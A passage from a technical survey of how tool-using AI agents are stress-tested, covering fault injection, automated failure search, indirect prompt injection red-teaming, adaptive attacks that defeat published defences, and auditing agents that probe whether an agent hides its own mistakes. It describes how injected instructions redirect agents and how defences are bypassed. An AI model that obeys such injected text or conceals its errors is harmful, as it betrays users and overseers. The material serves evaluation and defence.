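For a tool-using agent, the bigger limitation is that each test covers a single decision. The search never follows a disturbance through several steps, so it could not find the refund agent's failure B, which happens only after two timeouts in a row. Testing one decision at a time is cheap, though. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that 20 full trees, covering 24,000 decisions, take 9 million input tokens (375 per decision) and would cost $95 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices.

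### Letting a model write the disturbances

In the driving study, people wrote the menu and the program that turns each choice into a prompt, and they had to repeat this work for every environment. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write the disturbances in *AgentNoiseBench*. They studied logs of people using agents and sorted the problems into five types of user noise, such as ambiguous instructions and changes of topic, and five types of tool noise, such as incomplete replies and wrong facts.

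The search then works on the instructions given to the model that writes the noise. Call these instructions $\theta$ and the noise generator $G$. For a task $x$, the generator produces a disturbed version $G(x;\theta)$, and the search looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \text{harm}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\, G(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(x;\theta) \text{ being solvable}$$

$A_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference agent built on a strong model such as OpenAI's o3, and "harm" is the drop in its performance. The search revises the instructions, generates new noise, measures the drop and repeats. It then freezes the instructions and uses them to disturb every other agent.

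Freezing the instructions makes the comparison fairer because no agent faces noise designed for its own weaknesses, but it also means the test searches for the worst case of the reference agent only. Wang and colleagues argue that noise which disrupts a strong agent will be hard for the others too. Chakraborty and colleagues disagree with this kind of reasoning, arguing that one model is a poor substitute for another because every model behaved differently in their driving tests.

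The results of *AgentNoiseBench* fit both views. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the average success rate across all configurations tested was 64% without noise, 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise. Both kinds of noise lowered every configuration's success rate, so the noise does transfer. But tool noise lowered o3's success rate the least, from 70% to 57%. If o3 was the reference, the search found noise that was harmful in general but little that was specific to o3. A separate search against each agent might find failures that the shared noise misses.

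Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter score, under which a run passes only if the outcome is correct and a judging model finds every step valid. This excludes runs that reach the right answer by luck. Testers have to score the clean runs the same way, or part of the drop in score between clean and noisy runs will come from the stricter scoring rather than the noise.

The types of noise come from logs, but the search picks the most harmful examples of each type, which may not be typical. The search will also favor any unsolvable task that the solvability check misses, because every agent fails it. Even if the check rarely makes mistakes, unsolvable tasks could therefore make up a large share of the hardest ones. Having a person or a reference solution try to complete a sample of those tasks would reveal the problem.

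The rewriting can also be organised as a tree search. In *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), which tests models on questions rather than tool use, one model rewrites a question once for each wrong answer, to lead the tested model towards that answer. The search continues from the most promising rewrites, judged partly by how often the tested model still succeeds, and gives a lower value to questions that have been rewritten many times. This penalty is meant to save computation. It doesn't make the search favour likely failures, because it treats every round of rewriting alike, however strange the added text is.

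### Building new tests from explained failures

A long list of failures is of limited use if they all have the same cause. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for failure modes, which are groups of failures with a shared pattern of error. It tests language models on questions with checkable answers and divides its budget between two tree searches. The broad search tries questions on new topics, and the local search makes small changes to a question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the same error returns.

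Both searches use a selection rule like the one in AST's tree search, but with the share of new questions that the model gets wrong in place of the average return. One way to express the goal is

$$U = \sum_{k} \min(n_k, m)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of failures found in mode $k$ and $m$ is a cap. With a cap of 3, ten failures of a single kind score 3, while two failures in each of three kinds score 6. The search uses this as a guide and does not optimise it directly.

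The split between the two searches depends on the starting material. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method used 36% of its tests for the broad search when it started from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 76% when it started from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The model failed 68% of the questions generated from MMLU and 59% of those generated from HellaSwag. The search is designed to return to areas where the model fails, so these figures don't measure the model's error rate on ordinary questions.

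Agents are harder to test this way because each new test needs a working environment as well as a question. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from benchmark tasks that an agent has failed. A language model builds a variant of a task, changing the setting or operating demands but keeping the question and required outcome. If the agent fails the variant, another model analyzes the run and explains what the agent did or omitted, at which point and under which condition, and what would have corrected the error.

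ProbeAgent then tests the explanation by building sibling tasks that keep the suspected condition and change everything else. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that the refund is done but never made the confirmation call. One explanation is that it stops too early whenever a task ends with a check. A sibling task could then be a hotel booking that the agent has to verify. If the agent skips the check there too, the error probably comes from the agent. If it doesn't, something about the refund task may have caused the error.

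The method proposed 239 explanations, and 119 of them reached this stage within the budget. It tested 94 on at least three sibling tasks. For 48 of these, the error never came back. For 20, it came back in at least two-thirds of the siblings, which is the method's criterion for a recurring behavior, and for the other 26 it came back less often. About half of these plausible explanations therefore had no support, which is a good reason not to trust an explanation based on a single run.

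If an error doesn't recur in a few attempts at sibling tasks, that is weak evidence that it is specific to the original task. Suppose an error occurs in 10% of an agent's runs on the original task and on each sibling. If the agent attempts three siblings three times each, there is a 39% chance that the error never appears and the method wrongly labels it specific to the original task. With the same number of attempts, an error that occurs in 30% of runs will meet the criterion for a recurring behavior about 73% of the time. A tester who cares about rare errors needs more attempts per sibling.

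Most of the generated tests were faulty. The method first checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails, which excluded 349 candidates in 1,451 rounds of building. A separate model then compared the instructions with the checker and rejected another 638. In 565 rounds, it found a way to pass without doing the intended work, and in 255 it found that the checker required something the instructions didn't mention. Anyone who has a model build tests can expect to discard most of them, so cost estimates should include the discarded tests.

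Huang and colleagues started with 14 tasks and collected 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of model and agent program. Their method produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. One describes agents that plan a necessary call but never make it, and another describes agents that transfer a customer to a person and then skip the closing steps. Two people checked a sample of 30 failures. They accepted the assigned description 90% of the time and correctly rejected a similar but wrong one 83% of the time.

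The number of failure modes depends partly on how the method groups failures. Its usual rule requires the failures in a group to be more similar to each other than to any failure outside it. With this rule, the method sorted 961 failures into 505 groups. Without that requirement, it made 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures. The finer grouping was more accurate, but two testers can't compare their counts of failure modes unless they use the same rule.

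The number of failures each search found isn't a fair way to compare agents either, because each search took a different path. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the agents on the same five environments, with 18 attempts per agent. Failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano. The researchers chose environments that separate the agents well, so these rates don't apply to ordinary tasks. The rates are also imprecise because there were so few attempts, and the 95% interval for Kimi K3 runs from about 9% to 45%.

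### Simulated users and trained testers

The search can also vary the simulated user, a customer played by a language model. It changes how the customer talks while keeping the request the same. For the refund agent, the tester fixes the order, the reason for the refund and the facts the customer knows. The customer may ramble, answer a different question first, or give the wrong order number and correct it later. The search tries several such conversations, keeps the way of talking that causes the most failures and varies it further. A separate check removes any conversation in which the customer changes the request or withholds necessary information when the agent asks for it.

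Without this check, the correct outcome can change while the checker stays the same. One type of user noise in *AgentNoiseBench* is inconsistent instructions. If a customer asks for a refund and later for an exchange, an agent that arranges the exchange may be right and still fail the test. User noise lowered agents' performance less than tool noise did, and Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the simulated user is variable and hard to control. The simulated user also varies between clean conversations, so the tester needs several of them for comparison.

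All of these methods search again for each new task or set of tasks. A tester can instead use reinforcement learning to train a model to produce disturbances, rewarding it when the agent fails. Training takes many runs, but afterwards the model can disturb a new task on the first attempt. Evo-Attacker is one such model, and it is allowed to alter only a limited number of tool replies.

With such a limit, the trained tester has to learn which replies matter. In a run with 20 calls and a limit of two, it can choose from 190 pairs of replies, before counting the different ways to alter each one. A limit is also cruder than a disturbance model because it counts every alteration equally. Two stale replies from different systems count the same as two timeouts during one outage, even if the outage is far more common.

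*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines AST with trained testers. It trains a language model to write prompts that cause another model to produce toxic text. The prompts are meant to have low perplexity, which means that a language model assigns them high probability. This restores a likelihood term that the driving study leaves out. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the method requires access to token probabilities and that Hardy and colleagues did not apply it to decision-making.

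Requiring probable text makes sense for prompts, since it excludes nonsense that no ordinary user would type. It is much less useful for tool replies, because "Balance: $120" is equally probable as text whether the balance is current or a day old. A search that relied on perplexity would therefore treat stale data as no less likely than correct data.

### Choosing a search method

| Method | What the tester needs | Where the runs go | What it tends to find |
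|---|---|---|---|
| Preset list | An injector | One set of runs per fault | Failures from listed faults, usually one at a time |
| Tree search over a menu | An injector and a reliable reset | Promising combinations | Combinations of listed faults, often variations of one failure |
| Model-guided rewriting | A second model and a check that tasks stay solvable | New disturbances, many of which the check rejects | Failures that nobody thought to list |
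| Trained tester | Many cheap runs, and for some methods token probabilities | Training, before the first useful result | Failures in new tasks, often by a few repeated tricks |

The budget is usually the first limit on the choice of search method. Huang and colleagues report averages between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens per run in the *ProbeAgent* tests, depending on the model and agent program. That is roughly 300 to 9,300 times as many as one decision used in the driving study. Trying 240 disturbances five times each would take at least 134 million input tokens for a single task. If the budget allows only a few dozen runs, a preset list of the most common faults is the sensible choice. It also makes the cause of a failure easiest to identify, which is why Xu and colleagues disturbed one thing at a time.

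If the menu is small enough to try every combination, there is no need to search. The refund agent has 243 sequences, so running each one five times takes 1,215 runs. The driving study similarly had only 240 prompts per scenario, and its full searches visited nearly all of them. Tree search becomes worthwhile when there are far more combinations than the tester can run and when partial progress shows in the score. If a run that is one fault short of failure scores the same as an undisturbed run, the score can't guide the search, and random combinations may do as well.

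Some search methods need more access to the model than a tester has. An agent built on a company's hosted model returns text but may not return token probabilities, and it never returns gradients. Preset lists, tree search and rewriting need only text. If the tester also can't reset the environment, for example because the agent uses a live service, they can use only preset lists and repeated runs.

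A developer who wants to fix as many different problems as possible should use rewriting, and should group the failures by cause before counting them. Tree search and trained testers both tend to return to whatever worked last time, so they need a reward for variety, such as a cap on how many failures of one kind can count. A company that releases a new version of its agent every week may still prefer a trained tester, because it can spread the work of training over many releases. It would have to retrain the tester from time to time, since each release may fix the failures that the tester has learned to cause.

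To find the most likely failure, a tester needs a menu of disturbances with a probability for each, and a reward that includes those probabilities. Of the methods in the table, tree search over a menu fits this best. Failures found by rewriting or by a trained tester have no usable probability, so someone has to judge afterwards whether each disturbance could occur in ordinary use. With any method, it makes sense to keep part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for rerunning the reported failures with new samples.

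## Red-teaming the agent, and how it differs from disturbance testing

In red-teaming, a person or program plays an attacker who wants the agent to do a specific harmful thing. In a disturbance test of the refund agent, any run that loses money is a failure. A red-teamer might instead try to get a refund paid into their own account, and a run in which the agent overpays the right customer would not count as a success.

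### The attacker's goal, reach and attempts

Most red-teaming of tool-using agents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a legitimate task. For example, the refund agent might read a courier's delivery note to check whether a parcel arrived, and a malicious courier could add an instruction to send the money to someone else. The customer is honest and the agent still needs the rest of the note, so it has to ignore the instruction and use the facts around it. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and the agent only has to refuse.

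He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give a definition that covers both halves of this. Let $\tau'_i$ be the run on task $i$ in which the agent reads the attacker's text. Let $\Phi_{\text{adv}}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and $\Phi_u$ be 1 if it completes the user's. Over $N$ attacked tasks,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi_{\text{adv}}(\tau'_i), \qquad \text{UA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi_{u}(\tau'_i)$$

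ASR is the attack success rate and UA is the utility under attack. A tester needs both, because an agent that stops whenever it sees something odd has a low ASR but is useless. Under one fixed attack on a small model, a detector called PromptGuard held the ASR to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 16% of the users' tasks. With He and colleagues' proposed defence, the ASR was 1.4% and the agent completed 58%. Both measures can also be 1 in the same run, when the agent pays both the customer and the attacker and so gives the customer no reason to complain.

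The tester also has to state what the attacker can do. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who controls at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system works (including its defences) and can revise the attack. The attacker can't change the model's weights or the program that enforces the rules. A courier who can write only delivery notes can't make the balance stale, and so can't cause failures A and C.

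Red-team attacks come from fixed lists, adaptive programs and people. "Adaptive" has two meanings, which He and colleagues separate. Some attackers know the defence and design the attack around it, some watch what the agent does and revise the text after each attempt, and some do both.

### Finding where an attacker can write

In most benchmarks, people decide where the malicious text goes. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. A language model generates each environment as a working program with stored data, rules and tools. The system then looks for free-text fields that some tool can write to and the agent can read. An order's delivery note would qualify, but not its order number or timestamp. The system also runs the agent on the task without an attack and keeps only the fields that the agent reads.

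The resulting test has 28 environments, 512 tools and 87 tasks, which take about 16 steps on average. Mou and colleagues ran six types of attack on seven models, and used programs to check from the final state whether the user's task and the attacker's had each been completed. The table gives the attack success rates for three of the attack types and four of the models.

| Model | "Basic combined", used in earlier benchmarks | "Tool selection" | "Reasoning criteria" |
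|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2% | 75.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 59.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.7% | 65.9% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 32.6% | 63.2% |

A tester who used only the first type would conclude that all four models are nearly safe. Of the other two types, the newer model in each pair resists tool selection better than the older one but resists reasoning criteria worse.

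Attacks also worked more often when the agent read them early in the task, when they were near the end of a tool reply, and when the reply was free text instead of a structured format. Two tests with the same attack text can therefore give different success rates.

These rates include partial credit for attacks that achieve only some of their conditions. They also cover only fields that the agent is known to read, so they resemble failure rates among runs in which the agent encountered a fault. A low rate can also come from incompetence. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, often did better than larger ones, which Mou and colleagues attribute to its weaker ability to follow instructions. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, not a direct estimate of risk in production.

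An attack can also do damage without achieving the attacker's goal. GPT-4.1 completed 78.6% of the users' tasks without an attack and 41.3% under one of the six attack types. The attack success rate doesn't measure this drop, but a disturbance test would.

Attacks can also come through other agents. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built five simulated teams of agents, including a travel planner and a small software company. They instructed one agent in each team to keep up its normal role while manipulating the others into a chosen harmful action, and they excluded cases where the corrupted agent could perform the action itself. Success rates ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the model. Using a corrupted agent was much more effective than an injection through a tool or the user's instructions.

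Their check on the scoring is useful for any red-team test. On 100 sampled runs, a rule-based checker agreed with a person 98% of the time, and a language model acting as judge agreed 80% of the time. The judge often counted attacks as failures when they had succeeded in a slightly different way from the one specified, so using it would have made the agents look safer than they were.

### What happened when attackers adapted to each defence

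A defence can look strong because the attacks used to test it are older than the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human attackers. All four methods work by repeatedly proposing an attack, scoring the result and using the score to improve the next attack. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

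Spotlighting marks off untrusted text so that the model won't follow instructions in it. As few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of tool-using agents, succeeded against this defense, but the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate on the same benchmark rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adapted search. The adapted search succeeded somewhat less often, 71% of the time, against PIGuard, a separate detector.

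The defence MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs, since those probably come from the injected text. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time when given its details. A test that hides the defence from the attacker can therefore overstate how well the defence works.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with over 500 participants. In a selected subset of scenarios, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The search therefore missed attacks that people found, but this doesn't show that a typical person beats the search, because one success by anyone was enough.

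Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers large amounts of computing time, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. The defences were also tested on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. The rates do show that a low rate against fixed attacks was poor evidence that these 12 defences were robust. The researchers write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

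### Later replies

Later work mostly confirms the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though not always its size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. A smaller gap could mean better defences or weaker attackers, and a reader can't tell which from the rates alone.

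Defences outside the model have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, using an agent that spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was ordinary program code that checks each response before the user sees it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

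Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks every tool call against a set of rules. For the refund agent, a rule such as "pay only the customer who placed the order" would block a payment to the malicious courier, whatever the note said. It would not block a refund prompted by a note falsely reporting that a parcel never arrived, because that payment would go to the customer.

On a small open model, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written by hand to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That attack was weaker than the fixed ones, which an adaptive attacker could also use, so the best available attack still succeeds at least 4.2% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point that is consistent with their hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

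*RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, shows another way to get a misleadingly clean result. Its adaptive attacker learns from a reward for successful attacks, but in most set-ups no attack succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. A search for rare failures gets stuck in the same way if it has no miss distance. The paper therefore does not present the adaptive attacker's runs as evidence of robustness, and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

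A stronger attacker may succeed where such a search gets stuck. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) uses teams of attacking agents that share notes and can see each other's best attempts. Its 100 scenarios have harmless goals, such as making an agent that books tutoring sessions also log someone's health data. This separates the ability to resist injected instructions from the ability to recognise harm, which other tests mix. A model might refuse to delete files because it recognises the harm, but still follow a harmless instruction from the same source.

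The swarm succeeded even against models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. Every target was less resistant to more capable attackers, so a red-team result can go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. Google had switched off the protections outside its Gemini models for this test, so the result applies to the models and not the complete products. The score also covers only the model's first response after it reads the injected text, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have corrected itself later.

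### How the attacker searches

Two search methods can give very different success rates even with the same number of attempts. A study by He and colleagues compared two methods on 40 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo. One, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), rewrites an attack in several directions and drops the branches that a judging model scores poorly. The other, a genetic search, keeps a varied collection of attacks and evolves it over 31 generations of eight attacks each. Both used the same small models as attacker and judge and stopped at the first success.

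| Target model | Defence | TAP, up to 250 attempts | Genetic search, up to 248 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

A tester who ran only TAP on GPT-OSS-20B would report that attacks fail on half of the tasks, but the other search finds attacks that work on nearly all the tasks. TAP may discard early versions of an attack that would have worked after more changes.

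With 40 pairs, each success adds 2.5 percentage points to the success rate. The 0% for Llama is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% for this attacker on similar tasks. Neither search received instructions specific to PIPETTE. Since instructions specific to MELON raised the success rate against it from 76% to 95%, the defended models might do worse against an attacker who had studied their training.

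The same study gives a reason not to judge a red-teaming method by its success rate alone. Developers often train an agent on the attacks that red-teaming finds. On Qwen3-4B, the attacker PISmith broke 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer broke 33%. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the most successful of three new attacks still worked 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data gave the worse result in three of four comparisons. According to He and colleagues, this is partly because an attacker that finds one trick can apply it to many tasks, so training against it fixes only one weakness. PIPETTE rewards attacks that use a new strategy, much as a search for failures needs a reward for variety.

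All of these attacks place text in the environment for the agent to read. *DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead builds attacks from several steps. Its researchers generated 1,986 single-step attacks across 349 simulated environments. Some gather information, some plant something for later use, and others do the harm. A controlling model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, records what each step reveals and uses it to choose the next. For example, it can take a customer number from one system and use it in another. If a step fails, the model goes back and tries a different route.

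Across the 12 agents tested, the attack success rate ranged from 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% for Qwen3-235B, and it was above 70% for eight of them. These rates are per step, and the success rate of a whole campaign can be very different. If each step independently succeeds 70% of the time, a campaign that needs five successes in a row works 17% of the time, while one that needs only one success in five tries works 99.8% of the time.

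The experiment probably raised the rates by keeping the longest working part of each planned five-step chain that failed. The breakdown by type of risk also gives different figures, averaging 48% instead of 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The large differences between agents are informative, but the 83% figure is not the chance that a real intrusion succeeds.

### Why attempt budgets matter

An attacker who fails can often try again, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

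$$\text{ASR}@k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.02$, it grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 250 | 99.4% |

Suppose one developer reports a 2% attack success rate from single attempts, and another reports a 20% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the second figure is equivalent to about 0.22% per attempt. A single attack is therefore about one-ninth as likely to succeed against the second agent, even though its reported rate is ten times higher.

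That conversion works only if every target is equally hard. Suppose half of the tasks can never be broken and each attempt on the other half succeeds 4% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is still 2%, but 100 attempts break 49% of the tasks instead of 87%. Two agents with the same rate at one attempt can therefore differ widely at 100, and neither figure can be calculated from the other.

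Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, no longer Anthropic's newest model, against an adaptive attacker from the security company Gray Swan. In coding environments, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

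A simple mixture fits these figures closely. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%, the three rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. The close fit doesn't prove that 37% of the targets are safe. If each attempt against those targets had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the rate at 100 attempts would hardly change, but 10,000 attempts on each would succeed against most of them.

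Some papers now include the number of attempts in the measure's name. *CoER* (2026) reports ASR@k as the share of 1,187 test cases compromised by at least one of the first $k$ attacks, with the order of the attacks fixed beforehand. Otherwise, a tester could choose the order afterwards to make the first few attacks look stronger or weaker.

Results from competitions need the same care. Gray Swan also runs a public arena in which people try to hijack agents, and participants repeatedly succeeded against leading models. By autumn 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, recorded attacks from the arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These low rates don't show how often the same people would succeed with new attacks on those models.

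A fair comparison of two agents therefore uses the same tasks, the same attacker and the same number of attempts, and counts successes in the same way. Publishing the whole curve of attack success rate against number of attempts, starting from one, lets readers pick the point that suits their case, such as a few attempts for a system that blocks suspicious accounts quickly.

### Between attack and accident

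Some tests give the attacker a goal so broad that they look like disturbance tests. In *AdvSim2Real*, by Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), a web agent fills in forms on simulated pages, and the attacker wins whenever the agent fails to complete the task. The attacker can add one notice to a page during the run. In training, it earns credit only if the agent succeeds without the notice and fails with it, so it gets no credit for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

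Before any defensive training, the agent completed 75% of 150 tasks without an attacker, 48% on average against three specially trained attackers, and 23% when the attacker was Kimi K3, a general-purpose model. Hashmi and colleagues did not check that each task was still possible after the attack, and the model that simulates the pages can remove a control that the task needs. Some of the extra failures may therefore have been unavoidable for any agent.

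Red-teaming with an auditing agent doesn't require an attacker in the scenario. An auditing agent is a language model that plays both the user and the tools and tries to draw out bad behavior from the agent under test. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri works this way. A tester might ask the auditor to find out whether the refund agent hides its own mistakes. The auditor then invents a customer and an order, and writes the payment tool's replies when the agent calls it. It might first confirm a refund, then show that the agent sent the wrong amount, and then ask, as the customer, whether everything went well. Another model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent told the truth.

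The test resembles disturbance testing in that nobody in the scenario is hostile. The customer asks a fair question and the payment system reports correctly, so any lie comes from the agent. But the auditor targets a particular kind of bad behavior and keeps changing the situation to bring it out, as a red-teamer would. It also controls more than most attackers could, since it writes every message and every tool reply.

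An audit, like any emulated environment, is quick to set up, but an invented ledger may contradict itself and confuse the agent into saying something false. The grade also depends on a model's judgement, and Nasr and colleagues warn that such graders can be fooled. It is therefore best to treat a worrying conversation as a lead and rebuild it in a sandbox with real state and a program that checks the result.

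### The five kinds of test compared

| Test | Assumed cause | Channels | Objective | Role of probability | Output | Meaning of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Accident | Wherever the tester has an injector, mostly tool replies and timing | See how well the agent copes | Sets how often each fault occurs | Success rates with and without faults | Failures are uncommon at the tested fault rates |
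| Likely-failure search | Accident | Those in the disturbance model | Find the most probable failure | Part of the score | A failing run and its probability | This search found no failure, and no failure rate follows |
| Worst-case search | Left open | Those in the admissible set | Find the most damage | None, once the tester has chosen the set | The most damaging disturbance found | This search found no damage within the set |
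| Red-teaming | An attacker | Those the attacker can write to | Make the agent take a chosen harmful action | None in choosing the attack | Successful attacks and a success rate | These attackers failed within their attempts |
| Auditing agents | No outside attacker | User messages and tool replies, often all of them | Draw out a kind of bad behavior | None | Graded conversations | The auditor drew out nothing that the grader recognised |

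Only the method in the first row can directly estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, and only if its fault rates match real ones. The boundary between worst-case search and red-teaming is less clear than the table suggests. A trained tester like Evo-Attacker could count as either, depending on whether it is rewarded for any failure or only for failures an attacker would want.

### What each kind of test misses

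Red-teaming misses harm that nobody intends. Suppose the refund agent resists every malicious delivery note, so its attack success rate is 0%. It still has failures A (a stale balance) and B (two timeouts), which lose the shop money as often as before. More red-teaming through the notes would not find these failures, because they don't depend on what the notes contain.

Fault tests have the opposite gap, because a timeout or a stale balance contains nothing that could persuade the agent. An agent could pass all 243 combinations of timeouts and stale replies and still follow the first malicious note it reads. Randomly corrupting the note wouldn't help, since the chance of producing a persuasive instruction is practically zero. Even a person reading the replies might miss such an instruction. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful and looked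 like a routine part of the user's task.

Auditing can find behavior that the other two methods don't test for, such as an agent lying about a mistake when no fault or attacker caused it to. But an auditor that makes up the tool replies can't reveal defects in the real tools, such as the shop's payment server accepting the same refund twice.

Running the tests separately can also hide problems that a defence creates. Detectors like PromptGuard discard the whole tool reply when they suspect an injection, which leaves the agent without data it may need. If a detector wrongly flags the reply that confirms a refund, the agent is in the same position as after a timeout and may issue the refund again. The attack success rate would fall while the shop lost more money, so a developer who adds such a defence should repeat the fault tests with it switched on.

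## Judging whether a failure found by the tester could happen in use

A search or a red team finds failing runs, some of which could never happen outside the test. The tester can sort the runs by asking six questions about each one.

| Question | Where to look | What to do if the answer counts against the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the disturbance occur at all? | Logs, documentation and the people who run the tool | Correct the simulator and drop the failure |
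| How probable is it? | Logs, and the run's probability under several disturbance models | Rank it below likelier failures that cost as much |
| Did it need coordination or knowledge that no real cause has? | Repeat runs with the faults moved or the values redrawn | Keep it only if an attacker or a shared fault could supply them |
| Could any agent have succeeded? | A reference solution, or rules for what a competent agent does | Fix the tools instead of the agent |
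| Did the simulator or the checker produce it? | The tool replies in the run, and a replay in a different environment | Fix the test and run it again |
| Did the agent take the situation for real? | The agent's reasoning, and a more realistic version of the test | Treat the failure rate as uncertain in both directions |

The tester can ask these questions in any order, but it makes sense to do the quick checks first. Reading a run to look for a broken checker takes minutes, while estimating a probability can take weeks.

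### Whether the disturbance is possible and how probable it is

Lee and colleagues hand-sorted the near collisions from their two-aircraft search on the aircraft system ACAS X and considered how each would look in real operation. In some, a pilot received an instruction and flew the opposite way until the response delay ended, then obeyed. Pilots don't normally do this, and ACAS X seemed to resolve most such cases anyway. In others, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other's altitude just before they passed, which left the system too little time to respond.

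The search returned these runs even though its reward favors probable disturbances. It looks for the most probable failure from a given starting position, and from some positions every failure is improbable. The "most likely" failure is therefore only more likely than other failures from the same position, and can still be improbable.

The simulator also made the sudden manoeuvres look too likely. The real system alerts pilots to nearby traffic well before it tells them to climb or descend, and an alerted pilot is less likely to blunder into the other aircraft. The simulator omitted this effect, so Lee and colleagues considered the manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicted. A simulator for a tool-using agent can also leave out a real safeguard. Suppose the shop's real payment server holds a second refund on the same order until staff approve it, but the sandbox pays it immediately.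 Then in failure B (two timeouts, after which the shop pays twice), the shop loses $200 in the test but usually nothing in use.

A calculated likelihood also doesn't establish whether a failure could happen in use. Lee and colleagues give a probability density for each encounter they describe. It was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one in which the aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's delay, and about twelve times higher for another in which one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply. Yet they call the second combination operationally very rare. These densities aren't probabilities, and they depend on the units and on the number of time steps. The second encounter lasted 12 seconds longer. For an agent with a short list of possible faults, the figures are probabilities, but they are only as accurate as the disturbance model used to calculate them.

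Whether a failure is too rare to matter depends on how often the agent runs and what each failure costs. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a day, failure C (three stale replies) should occur about once in 100 days and cost $50 a day on average. Failure A (a stale balance) would occur about 100 times a day and cost $5,000 a day, so the shop should fix A first.

A fix can also do harm. If ACAS X gave alerts earlier, it would also give more unnecessary ones. A refund agent that reread every record five times would be safer but slower, and it would run into more timeouts because it would make more calls.

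### Coincidence, shared causes and deliberate choice

A search coordinates its disturbances, because it can put three faults in one run at exactly the calls where they do damage. Independent faults line up like this only by coincidence, but a shared cause or a person can line them up easily. Let $q$ be the share of runs in which something sets all three of C's replies together, and let $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_5$ be the probabilities that each reply is stale by chance. Then

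$$P(C) = q + (1-q)\,p_2\,p_3\,p_5$$

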